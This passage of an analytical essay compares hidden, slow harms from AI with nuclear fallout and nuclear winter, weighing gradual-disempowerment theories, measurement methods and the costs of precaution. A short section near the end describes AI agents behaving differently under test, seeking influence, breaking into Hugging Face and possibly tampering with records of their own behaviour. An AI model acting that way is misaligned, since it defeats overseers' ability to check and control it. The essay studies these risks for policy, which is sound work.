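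Wildfires provide better measurements of how smoke behaves at high altitude. Black carbon in smoke from the Australian fires of 2019–20 climbed to 35 kilometres and was detectable for at least 15 months, which shows that soot does heat the air and rise. But those fires put less than a million tonnes of smoke into the stratosphere, and trees burn differently from cities. CISAC's abstract describes measurements of smoke from burning buildings as non-existent. In a letter to *The Scientist*, apparently from 1989, Palmer complained that people in this debate trusted computer models over observation. His complaint was fair, and more than thirty years later it still applies to the most important part of the theory, the smoke from burning cities.

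### The 2025 assessment

Congress ordered a new official study in its defence legislation for 2021. The National Academies had last completed a comprehensive one in 1985. The Academies' committee for the new study proposed four scenarios for future modelling, with 1, 150, 400 and 2,000 warheads. Many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than today's stockpiles contain.

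The committee did no modelling of its own and did not estimate how much any of its scenarios would cool the Earth. It considered climate simulation relatively robust but found much larger gaps in knowledge about fires, emissions and human behaviour. It called the removal of smoke by rain a major unknown. The study's terms of reference excluded fallout.

The committee stressed that uncertainty builds up along the chain from explosion to famine. Suppose the estimates of the soot produced, the share that reaches the stratosphere and the cooling per tonne could each be off by a factor of two. If all three are wrong in the same direction, the estimated cooling is off by a factor of eight. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error is a factor of 2^√3, or about 3.3. An error of that size is the difference between a bad harvest and a famine, and predicting a famine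 also requires estimating how governments and traders would react.

Better data would help, but according to Toon, no federal agency has set up a research programme in 40 years. A United Nations scientific panel is due to report in 2027. *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), published by the Pugwash conference organisation, describes the panel's work as one of the efforts now updating the science.

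### AI as nuclear winter

In May 2023 hundreds of prominent people in AI signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Two security experts, Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack, objected to the comparison with nuclear war in *Today's AI Threat*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in February 2024. They argued that it treats AI as a sudden blow that destroys everything, an early Cold War picture of nuclear danger that ignores what people learned later. They thought AI was more like nuclear winter, which would disrupt global systems through complex and uncertain cascades. Their examples were disinformation that sows distrust, algorithms that increase polarisation and synthetic media that undermine a shared sense of reality. They also warned that all-or-nothing thinking had driven some of the most dangerous dynamics of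 the arms race.

The history of nuclear winter gives their argument some support, since attention to the blast probably did help people overlook the smoke. Cascades also matter in wars too small to darken the sky. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited exchange could raise food prices and bring down water and power systems far from any explosion.

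But a nuclear winter would be caused by a sudden event, a nuclear war. A government that worries only about the blasts still has a reason to prevent the war, and doing so would also prevent the winter. AI's slower harms have no such trigger, so preventing an AI takeover would not prevent them. That makes the risk of overlooking them greater than the analogy implies. The examples from 2024 are also weaker than they sound. The philosopher Adam Bales, who takes cascading harm from AI seriously, thinks it plausible that disinformation campaigns had little effect on election results up to early 2025.

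### Feedback and accumulation

Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack offer a comparison, while *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) tries to explain the mechanism. It builds on the idea of structural risk and divides its sources into three: causes that exist in society before an AI system arrives, causes within the system itself, and feedback loops between the two. For example, two insurers competing to settle claims cheaply might both use an AI system that makes errors nobody can easily explain. The competition is a structural cause, and the error-prone system is a technical one. If using the system leads both firms to dismiss the staff who could have caught the errors, they come to depend on it more, which creates a feedback loop. Kilian argues that such dynamics can destabilise trust, shift power and erode people's ability to make decisions.

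In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) explains how loops like this might end in catastrophe. The usual "decisive" scenario is an abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system taking over. In the "accumulative" scenario, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a fictional 2040 in which manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and mass unemployment worsen one another.

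A simple model, which is not Kasirzadeh's, shows why gradual weakening could matter so much. Suppose that each failure in a network causes *k* further failures on average. One initial failure then leads to a total of

1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*)

failures, as long as *k* is below 1. With *k* = 0.5 the total is 2, and with *k* = 0.9 it is 10. At *k* = 1 there is no limit. The same arithmetic governed Fermi's reactor. The model leaves out repair, which is what people normally do when something breaks.

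Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to greenhouse gases and to the build-up of nuclear weapons, in which each addition slightly raises the danger of war. Nuclear winter strengthens the second comparison. The United States had more than 100 bombs by 1950. If Robock and colleagues are right about the effects of 100 bombs on cities, the world may have crossed a threshold that nobody would describe for another three decades. The exact date depends on how much flammable material cities contained at the time. Each new bomb looked much like the last, and nothing visible happened when the arsenal became large enough to have these effects.

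### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that requires neither a sudden shock nor an AI system that seeks power. It argues that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately control them, through voting, strikes and choices about what to buy, and partly because these systems need people. Firms need workers, workers spend their wages, and states need taxpayers and officials. For example, someone can buy a cup of coffee because thousands of people earn a living by supplying it, and because the buyer earns a living too. American consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to labour for more than a century.

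If AI systems do most work better and more cheaply, that dependence fades. Competition pushes firms to hand decisions to AI, since close human supervision makes them slower and more expensive. People who expect AI to take over a job also stop training for it, which makes the change harder to reverse. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder outcome, in which people stay rich but lose influence over the economy, from a worse one, in which they are outbid for land and energy and can't meet basic needs.

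The theory's weakest step is the inference that people whose work is unnecessary will be ignored. Pensioners do little paid work, but politicians court them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that pensioners live in a society where almost everyone else's labour still matters, and that nobody has seen what happens to elections when hardly anyone's labour matters. That is true, but it means the theory's central claim concerns conditions with no close precedent.

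### Can anyone test these theories?

No number of decades without a collapse can disprove a theory that predicts one at an unknown threshold and date. Kasirzadeh leaves the values of the thresholds to other work, and the time axis on the diagram of the two kinds of risk has no units.

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, replies that this sets the wrong standard. When NASA plans a mission, it looks for failures plausible enough to need exploring, without first proving they will happen. Bales's model consists of three claims: that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that these will interact to do much more damage than they would separately, and that the total could amount to a catastrophe. Bales argues only that each claim is plausible, and deliberately focuses on ways things could go badly.

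This is a good reason to study the risk but a poor guide to how much to spend on it. Even if each claim had a 50 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be 12.5 per cent. A 12.5 per cent chance of existential catastrophe would be alarming, but no one has evidence for the 50 per cent figure. NASA, by contrast, knows a great deal about how valves and engines fail.

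Nuclear winter suggests a better reply, because researchers can test the steps in a causal argument before the final outcome occurs. For example, they can measure smoke from a burning building. Similarly, economists can track labour's share of income, and engineers can record whether failures in AI systems spread further each year, as the simple model predicts when *k* rises. If labour's share held steady while AI did most of the work, that would be a serious problem for Kulveit and colleagues' argument.

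The AI theories still have a harder task, because theories of accumulative risk are almost entirely about human behaviour. The National Academies found that the physical climate was the best-understood part of the chain of effects from a nuclear war and that human behaviour was among the least certain, although policy depends on it most. Kilian recommends scenario mapping and simulation, but a simulated society has no equivalent of the laws of radiation to constrain its results.

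### Would people notice and correct course?

People did eventually notice the risk of nuclear winter. Ronald Reagan discussed it in an interview in 1985, and Mikhail Gorbachev later called the knowledge "a great stimulus to us". The world's nuclear arsenal has since shrunk to less than a sixth of its size. Robock and colleagues partly credit the theory, though they helped to develop it and the superpowers had other reasons to disarm. The correction was also incomplete, since more than 12,000 warheads were left in 2023.

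Kulveit and colleagues reply that noticing may not be enough, because pressure in one system spreads to the others. Voters might ask the state to protect jobs, but companies that profited from replacing workers could spend those profits on changing policy and public opinion. In the milder version of their scenario, growth and technical progress would also make the shift easy to miss.

The 1963 test ban is evidence that rivals can give up something they both want, though they lost little because they could still test underground. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions has no equally good substitute for the speed it gives up. Correction could therefore be expensive, but it would not necessarily fail. Governments already make companies bear costs that competition would otherwise remove, such as the costs of safety standards and minimum wages.

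### Attention for loss of control

The remaining worry is that talk of slow cascades will draw researchers and politicians away from the danger that an AI system escapes human control. Bales wants people to study both risks and presents the polycrisis model as an addition to work on AI takeover. Kasirzadeh hopes that the accumulative view can bring together people who worry about extinction and people who worry about present harms, two groups that often treat each other's concerns as a distraction.

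That is sensible, but it doesn't remove the competition for money and staff. Bales also assumes that change will stay slow enough for people to follow and that no AI agent will have insatiable goals. Those assumptions are reasonable for exploring one scenario, but they exclude the cases that worry takeover researchers most, so we can't conclude from the model that takeover deserves less attention. If slow harms leave plenty of time to respond, as Google DeepMind assumes in its definition of structural risk, there is a case for working on sudden ones first.

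Nuclear winter is a reason not to rely on having time to respond to a gradual danger, because decades passed before anyone recognised the effect. Gradual and sudden dangers from AI may also be connected. A country that had gradually handed its power grid, payments and procurement to AI would find it much harder to switch off a system that turned against it. Keeping people able to run those services would help with both dangers, and a government could start on it without deciding which is larger.

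## What the eight cases share and where AI differs

The table sets the eight cases side by side under the five questions asked at the start.

| Case | Who foresaw the harm | Who could detect it | Delay before the public knew | Who bore it | What ended the exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igniting the atmosphere (1942) | Teller raised it; his colleagues ruled it out | Nobody, except by calculation | No harm to recognise | Nobody | It never began |
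| Trinity (1945) | Frisch and Peierls in 1940; Hirschfelder and Magee a month before the test | The project's own monitors, within hours | 65 years, to the first public government map | Ranching families, without their knowledge | Radioactive decay |
| Kodak's film (1945 on) | Apparently nobody in 1945; the AEC by 1951 | Kodak, from its own film | 4 years for the fallout; 46 for the AEC's warnings to the industry | Film makers, who got warnings from 1951 | The end of atmospheric tests |
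| Castle Bravo (1954) | Eisenbud's group expected distant fallout | An AEC meter, within hours; Japanese scientists, within weeks | 2 weeks; nearly a year for an official account | Marshall Islanders, Japanese fishermen and US servicemen | Evacuation, for some |
| Strontium-90 (1950s) | AEC scientists, by 1953 | The AEC in secret, then health officials and volunteers | About 3 years, to the first published results | Children everywhere | The 1963 treaty |
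| Iodine-131 (1951–62) | Some scientists, by the mid-1950s | Any laboratory that tested fresh local milk | 46 years, to dose estimates for every county | Children who drank the milk | The end of atmospheric tests |
| Steel (1945 on) | Detector builders, who expected more than measurements found | Physics laboratories | Until 1972, for the main measurements | Detector builders, who could buy older steel | The treaty and radioactive decay |
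| Nuclear winter | Nobody before 1982 | Atmospheric scientists, by calculation | About 30 years after arsenals may have grown large enough | Nobody so far | The risk remains |

Fallout did some damage in six of these cases. In three of the six (Trinity, Castle Bravo and strontium-90), people in or close to a bomb programme had recognised the danger beforehand. With film and milk, people learned of the danger after the first exposures but years before the last. Only nuclear winter went unrecognised by everyone for decades.

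The organisation running the tests often found the evidence before outsiders did. It had the first evidence at Trinity and after Bravo. It collected bones to measure strontium-90 before volunteers collected teeth, and Harold Knapp, a member of its staff, worked out the doses from milk. Outsiders were first in the cases of film, steel and nuclear winter, but they did more to publicise the hazards than to detect them. Bravo became news when a fishing boat sailed into a Japanese port, and Americans learned their counties' iodine doses because Congress had ordered a health institute to estimate them.

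The delays ranged from two weeks to 65 years, and the time cancer takes to develop explains little of the difference. Scientists can estimate a radiation dose long before anyone falls ill from it, so the government could have published its New Mexico readings in 1945. The delays were longest where almost everyone with good measurements worked for the government.

These counts are rough. Dating public recognition of iodine-131 from the 1979 Utah leukaemia study would give 28 years instead of 46. A bigger problem is that the cases aren't independent, because most of them came from one American weapons programme. The pattern may reflect the habits of a secretive Cold War organisation more than the nature of powerful technologies in general.

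### What researchers take from nuclear history

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI, and sorted them into four problem areas:

- **The early years of a powerful technology.** One study looks at the physicist Leó Szilárd, who urged colleagues to keep fission research secret before the bomb existed and had limited success at best. Others examine the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of nuclear materials, which the Soviet Union saw as a way to lock in American dominance.
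- **International security.** The best-known idea here is "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rival countries hold back from building superintelligence because each could attack the other's AI infrastructure.
- **International institutions and agreements.** Many works ask whether AI needs an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and most of them stress how badly the model fits.
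- **Domestic safety regulation.** This is a newer area that borrows from reactor safety, for example by requiring developers to show that a risk is below a threshold fixed in advance.

Hatz's summaries never mention fallout, and the bibliography does not include the article in which Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack compared AI to nuclear winter. The work on reactor safety comes closest, but it is about preventing accidents and paying for them, whereas most fallout came from tests that went as planned. Fallout is probably missing because people who want to prevent a war or a loss of control study treaties and arms races, and fallout was largely a matter of public health.

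Hatz argues that most uses of the nuclear analogy don't require AI and nuclear weapons to be closely similar, though critics often object that the two are too different to compare. Deterrence theory provides terms for describing competition between states, including how AI competition differs. Failed policies serve as warnings. Old proposals make radical ideas easier to discuss. Niels Bohr, for example, seriously asked Churchill and Roosevelt to consider international control of atomic energy. Finding that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful. For example, inspectors can look for the radiation from uranium, but computer chips give off none.

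The fallout analogy can be a useful source of ideas even if AI works nothing like strontium-90. For example, it can prompt someone to suggest that outsiders should be able to measure AI's effects. But the forecast that AI probably has hidden harms because nuclear bombs did holds only if AI is similar to bombs in whatever hid the harm.

Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that the differences between AI and nuclear weapons outweigh the similarities. Their chart lists ten of each, so their conclusion depends on how much each one matters. A reactor can generate electricity without the enrichment or reprocessing that a bomb requires, which helps inspectors separate peaceful uses from military ones. Peaceful and harmful uses of AI are harder to separate this way, because a system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Anyone can copy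 an openly released model and cheaply remove its safeguards. Governments also have much less control over who builds AI. In 2023, companies produced 51 notable models and governments produced two.

Klyman and Piliero would therefore regulate what countries do with AI more than who has it. They point to an agreement under which the American and Soviet navies warned each other of dangerous manoeuvres, and suggest that governments could similarly announce AI incidents or the start of large training runs.

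Their article is also a fair example of what Hatz describes, since its advice is based partly on which nuclear policies would fail. But most of the differences they identify concern stopping the spread of a weapon, not detecting slow harm. Open release makes control difficult, but it helps with detection because independent researchers can download a model and test it.

Other writers keep the nuclear comparison for more practical reasons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) admits that no historical analogy is perfect but uses this one partly because AI researchers already share intuitions about deterrence. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) compares the consequences of the two technologies, not their physics, and names the speed at which AI spreads as the key difference. Both choices are reasonable for discussing catastrophe, but an analogy's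 familiarity is weak evidence that it fits, and may help explain why the bomb gets so much more attention than its fallout.

### Measurement without physics

Fallout obeys known physics and has a unit of dose, but there is no such unit for exposure to AI, and no theory predicts what ten years of chatbot use will do to someone. The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* points out that a minor change to a model can make it more or less safe, while the physics of radiation stays the same.

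This weakens the analogy as evidence, but it doesn't suggest that AI is safer. Li and colleagues point out that difficulty in detecting a cumulative harm is not evidence that the harm is absent. Even with good physics, the dispute over the effects of the smallest doses of fallout has continued for decades after atmospheric testing ended.

AI researchers have the big advantage of being able to run experiments on people. It would have been unethical to give contaminated milk to half the children in a town, chosen at random. Li and colleagues describe a four-week trial that randomly assigned people to different ways of using a chatbot. The assigned conditions made no significant difference to the outcomes measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the researchers had not assigned the amount of use, so the chatbot may not have been the cause. In another study,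 three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with their real-world social interactions. Week-long studies of AI companions found that using them briefly reduced loneliness.

So AI's effects on people can be measured, at least over weeks. Companies more often test single answers, and Li and colleagues argue that finding no unacceptable answer in a sample can't show that a system is safe for sustained use. They want companies to state which people they studied and for how long, and to provide more evidence for a product sold as a personal adviser than for a tool that does one task. Setting different requirements for the two seems sensible, though a four-week trial would still miss any harm that takes as long to appear as those caused by radiation.

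### Benefits to the people exposed

Children in Utah who drank milk contaminated with radioactive iodine got nothing in return, except whatever protection the bombs gave their country. AI is a general-purpose technology, and many people use it because it helps them. Milk drinkers would have lost nothing if the Nevada tests had ended earlier, but students would lose useful help if a good AI tutor were withdrawn. Much of the moral objection to fallout is that people were exposed involuntarily, and this objection is weaker where people choose a product and benefit from it.

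Not everyone affected by AI has chosen it. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* gives the example of a hiring system that consistently ranks certain candidates a little lower. The candidates can't see this happening, and the employer benefits.

Benefits can also make harm harder to find. Li and colleagues cite research on adolescents in which social media use went with better well-being for some, worse for others and little change for the rest. Suppose nine in ten users of a chatbot gain one point on a well-being scale and the tenth loses nine points. The average change is

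0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0,

so a trial that reported only the average would find no effect, although a tenth of the users were much worse off. Researchers can look at subgroups, but if they try enough of them, some will show an effect by chance. Private ownership does not solve this either, since markets are good at punishing quick, visible failures, as Nielsen argues, and this harm would be neither.

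### Systems that act

Unlike fallout, an AI agent can pursue a goal, work with other agents and behave differently during a test.

The essay *What failure looks like* describes two ways AI could lead to catastrophe. In the first, machine learning makes people better at getting whatever they can measure, which leads to a "slow-rolling catastrophe". In the second, training produces systems that try to expand their own influence, and these eventually cause sudden breakdowns.

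Fallout resembles the slow version in that the AEC's monitors measured what was easy to measure, gamma rays in the open air, and missed the contamination in milk. But fallout's history is no guide to dealing with a system that seeks influence. Fallout can't take actions like those of OpenAI's agents, which set up a message board before they broke into Hugging Face.

This limit has no good answer, so people who worry about losing control of AI will need to find most of their guidance elsewhere. One lesson that still applies is the need for evidence outside the control of an AI system and its developer, which becomes even more important if the system could tamper with the records of its own behaviour.

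### How often warnings prove right

We remember the people who warned of a disaster that then happened. Suppose critics warn of hidden harm from 40 of 100 new technologies, and 10 of the 100 turn out to do such harm, including 8 that the critics had warned about. A historian who studies the 10 harmful technologies will find that critics foresaw the harm 80 per cent of the time. But only 8 of the 40 warnings, or 20 per cent, were right, and that is the rate that matters to someone who hears a new warning.

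The numbers are invented, but the eight nuclear cases have this bias. They give some idea of how often somebody had foreseen a harm that occurred, but very little idea of how often a forecast of harm comes true. They do include some fears that did not come true or were exaggerated. The atmosphere didn't ignite, most of the radioactivity in steel was probably natural, and the survivors' children have shown no elevated risk.

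Hatz also reports Ord's warning that history offers no direct counterfactuals. Nobody can rerun the 1950s with an honest AEC. According to another study that Hatz cites, nuclear weapons are a single case and the historical record may be biased. The bias can run in both directions, because harms that nobody discovered are missing from the record too. New Mexico, for example, had no tumour registry in the years after Trinity that might have revealed such harm.

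A warning that is right only one time in five may still deserve attention, depending on what it costs to check. If the probability that it is right is *p*, the loss that an early check would prevent is *L* and the check costs *C*, then checking pays when

*p* × *L* > *C*.

With *p* = 0.2, the loss has to be more than five times the cost to justify a precaution. Ruling out the end of the world easily met that test, because it took only a few physicists' time. The formula supports a ban much less strongly, because banning a useful technology costs far more than studying it.

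### The cost of too much fear

Avoiding a technology can also harm people. *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025), a commentary from the think tank CNAS, warns that one large AI disaster could turn the public against AI, as accidents turned it against nuclear power. In the early 1970s more than half of Americans supported building more nuclear plants. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, and by 1984 nearly two-thirds were opposed. The commentary associates Three Mile Island with a 72 per cent fall in reactor construction worldwide, and says countries were over 90 per cent less likely to build reactors after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. The full version, in Just Security, recommends light oversight to prevent both an AI disaster and the crackdown that could follow. It calls for government experts who understand AI, tests of the most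 advanced models and a central system for reporting incidents.

The 72 per cent figure is doubtful. In *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*, Csereklyei (2013) used data from 31 countries between 1965 and 2009 and found that Chernobyl reduced construction starts worldwide but Three Mile Island did not. Starts had already dropped significantly from 1977, when the industry was struggling with overcapacity, inflation and high investment costs. If we simply compared the years before and after 1979, we would attribute to the accident a decline that had begun earlier. Another study that Csereklyei cites did find a significant effect from both accidents, so the question remains open.

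After Chernobyl, too, rival energy interests added to the opposition that fear created. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) found that fossil fuel companies gave more to American election campaigns after the accident, and that these donations became associated with votes against nuclear power. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by mining unions became much more likely to speak against it. Makarin, Qian and Wang estimate that the air pollution that resulted from building fewer reactors has led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide, but they warn against taking the number literally, and they could not put a value on the accidents that extra reactors might have had. It isn't clear that stopping construction made nuclear power safer, because owners kept old reactors running past their planned retirement, and such reactors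 have more accidents.

Japan shut down its reactors after the Fukushima accident of 2011 and burned fossil fuels instead. Electricity became more expensive, people used less of it, and more of them died in very cold weather. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimates that these deaths outnumbered those from the accident. A Cato Institute brief on the study (2020) puts deaths from the evacuation at 1,232 and projected deaths from radiation at 130. These figures show that a precaution can kill many people, although they slightly understate the benefit of the evacuation, because more people would have received high doses if everyone had stayed.

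Worry may harm people even without a change in policy. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* describes a survey in Ukraine 20 years after the accident, in which an extra dose equal to one year of natural radiation was correlated with lower life satisfaction. A dose that small is unlikely to have made people unhappy by damaging their bodies. More plausible causes are anxiety about the dose and the disruption and poverty that may have come with living in a contaminated area.

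All this is a strong reason not to shut down useful AI because of an analogy, but a weak reason not to measure AI's effects, since the deaths in Japan came from closing reactors, not inspecting them. Secrecy can also add to the fear. The Soviet government waited 36 hours before telling local residents about Chernobyl, and Swedish monitors detected the radiation before Soviet news acknowledged it. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* quotes the risk consultant Peter Sandman, who argued that officials end up with more public outrage when they pay less attention to it. If he is right, a company that plays down slow harms makes a backlash more likely.

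Some people in AI talk almost hopefully about a Chernobyl-style disaster. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton expects one this year or next, according to Landymore (2026), in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*. He envisions an AI-powered attack on the energy supply that causes a huge power failure, and thinks it might make world leaders pay attention. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, told NDTV that the head of one AI company had privately called a Chernobyl-scale disaster the best case, because it would get governments to regulate.

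A disaster might prompt political action, but it would be a poor way to learn about slow harms. Rules written after a blackout would mostly deal with blackouts. The Bravo nuclear test made fallout famous in 1954, but families in Utah were still drinking contaminated milk in 1962.

### Other analogies

*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* observes that choosing an analogy for AI also means arguing for who should be in charge of it. Comparing AI to nuclear weapons favours arms control and a small group of experts with security clearances, while comparing it to electricity favours investment.

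The essay itself uses PFAS, a family of long-lasting synthetic chemicals found in raincoats and food packaging. Around 1961, toxicologists at the chemical company DuPont noticed that low doses seemed to enlarge rats' livers. The company suppressed the evidence, and public research took decades to catch up. This case fits commercial AI better than fallout does, because a private firm held the evidence and people were exposed through products they bought.

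The comparison with chemicals also brings in a regulatory tradition. By the early 1980s, American agencies were producing very different estimates of risk from the same studies because they made different assumptions about low doses. A 1983 report known as the Red Book recommended that they separate the question of how large a risk is from the question of what to do about it. When an AI developer picks the tests and then declares its model fit for release, outsiders can't easily tell whether that conclusion came from the evidence or from the choice of tests. According to the essay, chemicals are an imperfect match for AI, because restricting a system that produces text raises questions of free expression that restricting an industrial chemical does not. A company can also withdraw a model after release, which isn't possible with PFAS in the water supply.

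Leaded petrol is a better fit for products that work well for the people who buy them. Changing Lanes' *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I* (2024) recounts that General Motors added lead to stop engines knocking, although one of its own chemists had shown that ethanol, which could not be patented, would also work. The physician Alice Hamilton warned in 1925 that leaded petrol was a public health hazard, but it remained standard for another fifty years. Also in 1925, countries agreed to outlaw chemical weapons, only twelve years after a laboratory accident had drawn attention to mustard gas. Changing Lanes uses mustard gas as the model for AI that is obviously a weapon, and leaded petrol for AI such as a companion app that draws lonely people further into isolation. The difference in timing is large, but Hamilton is also an example of the selection problem, because people remember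 her for having been right.

Civil nuclear accidents are a good analogy for AI systems that run something important and could fail suddenly. In *Invisible Risk*, Saarinen (2026) traces Chernobyl to design flaws, overconfident operators, organisational culture and political pressure, and sees the same factors in the AI industry. The remedies include independent oversight and mandatory incident reporting. Saarinen also argues that such catastrophes are products of institutions, not accidents. One disaster can't establish that without a comparison with plants that had the same faults but no disaster.

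Social media, the analogy Li and colleagues chose, is probably the closest match for chatbots. A feed learns from what people click, shows them more of it and changes what they click next. Chatbots can strengthen this feedback loop, because a feed mostly chooses among existing posts, while a chatbot writes a new answer to the user's latest objection and may remember a fear the user mentioned weeks ago. The analogy is limited because social media's effects vary so much from person to person that research on them offers AI researchers methods to copy but few settled results.

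The fallout analogy fits best where the people exposed are not customers. A family near a test site couldn't avoid exposure by switching to another supplier, and the agency that judged the danger also built the bombs and could classify the radiation readings. Military AI and models that a company uses only internally have much in common with that situation. Popular chatbots have much less in common with it, and lead or social media is usually a better analogy for the risks to their users.
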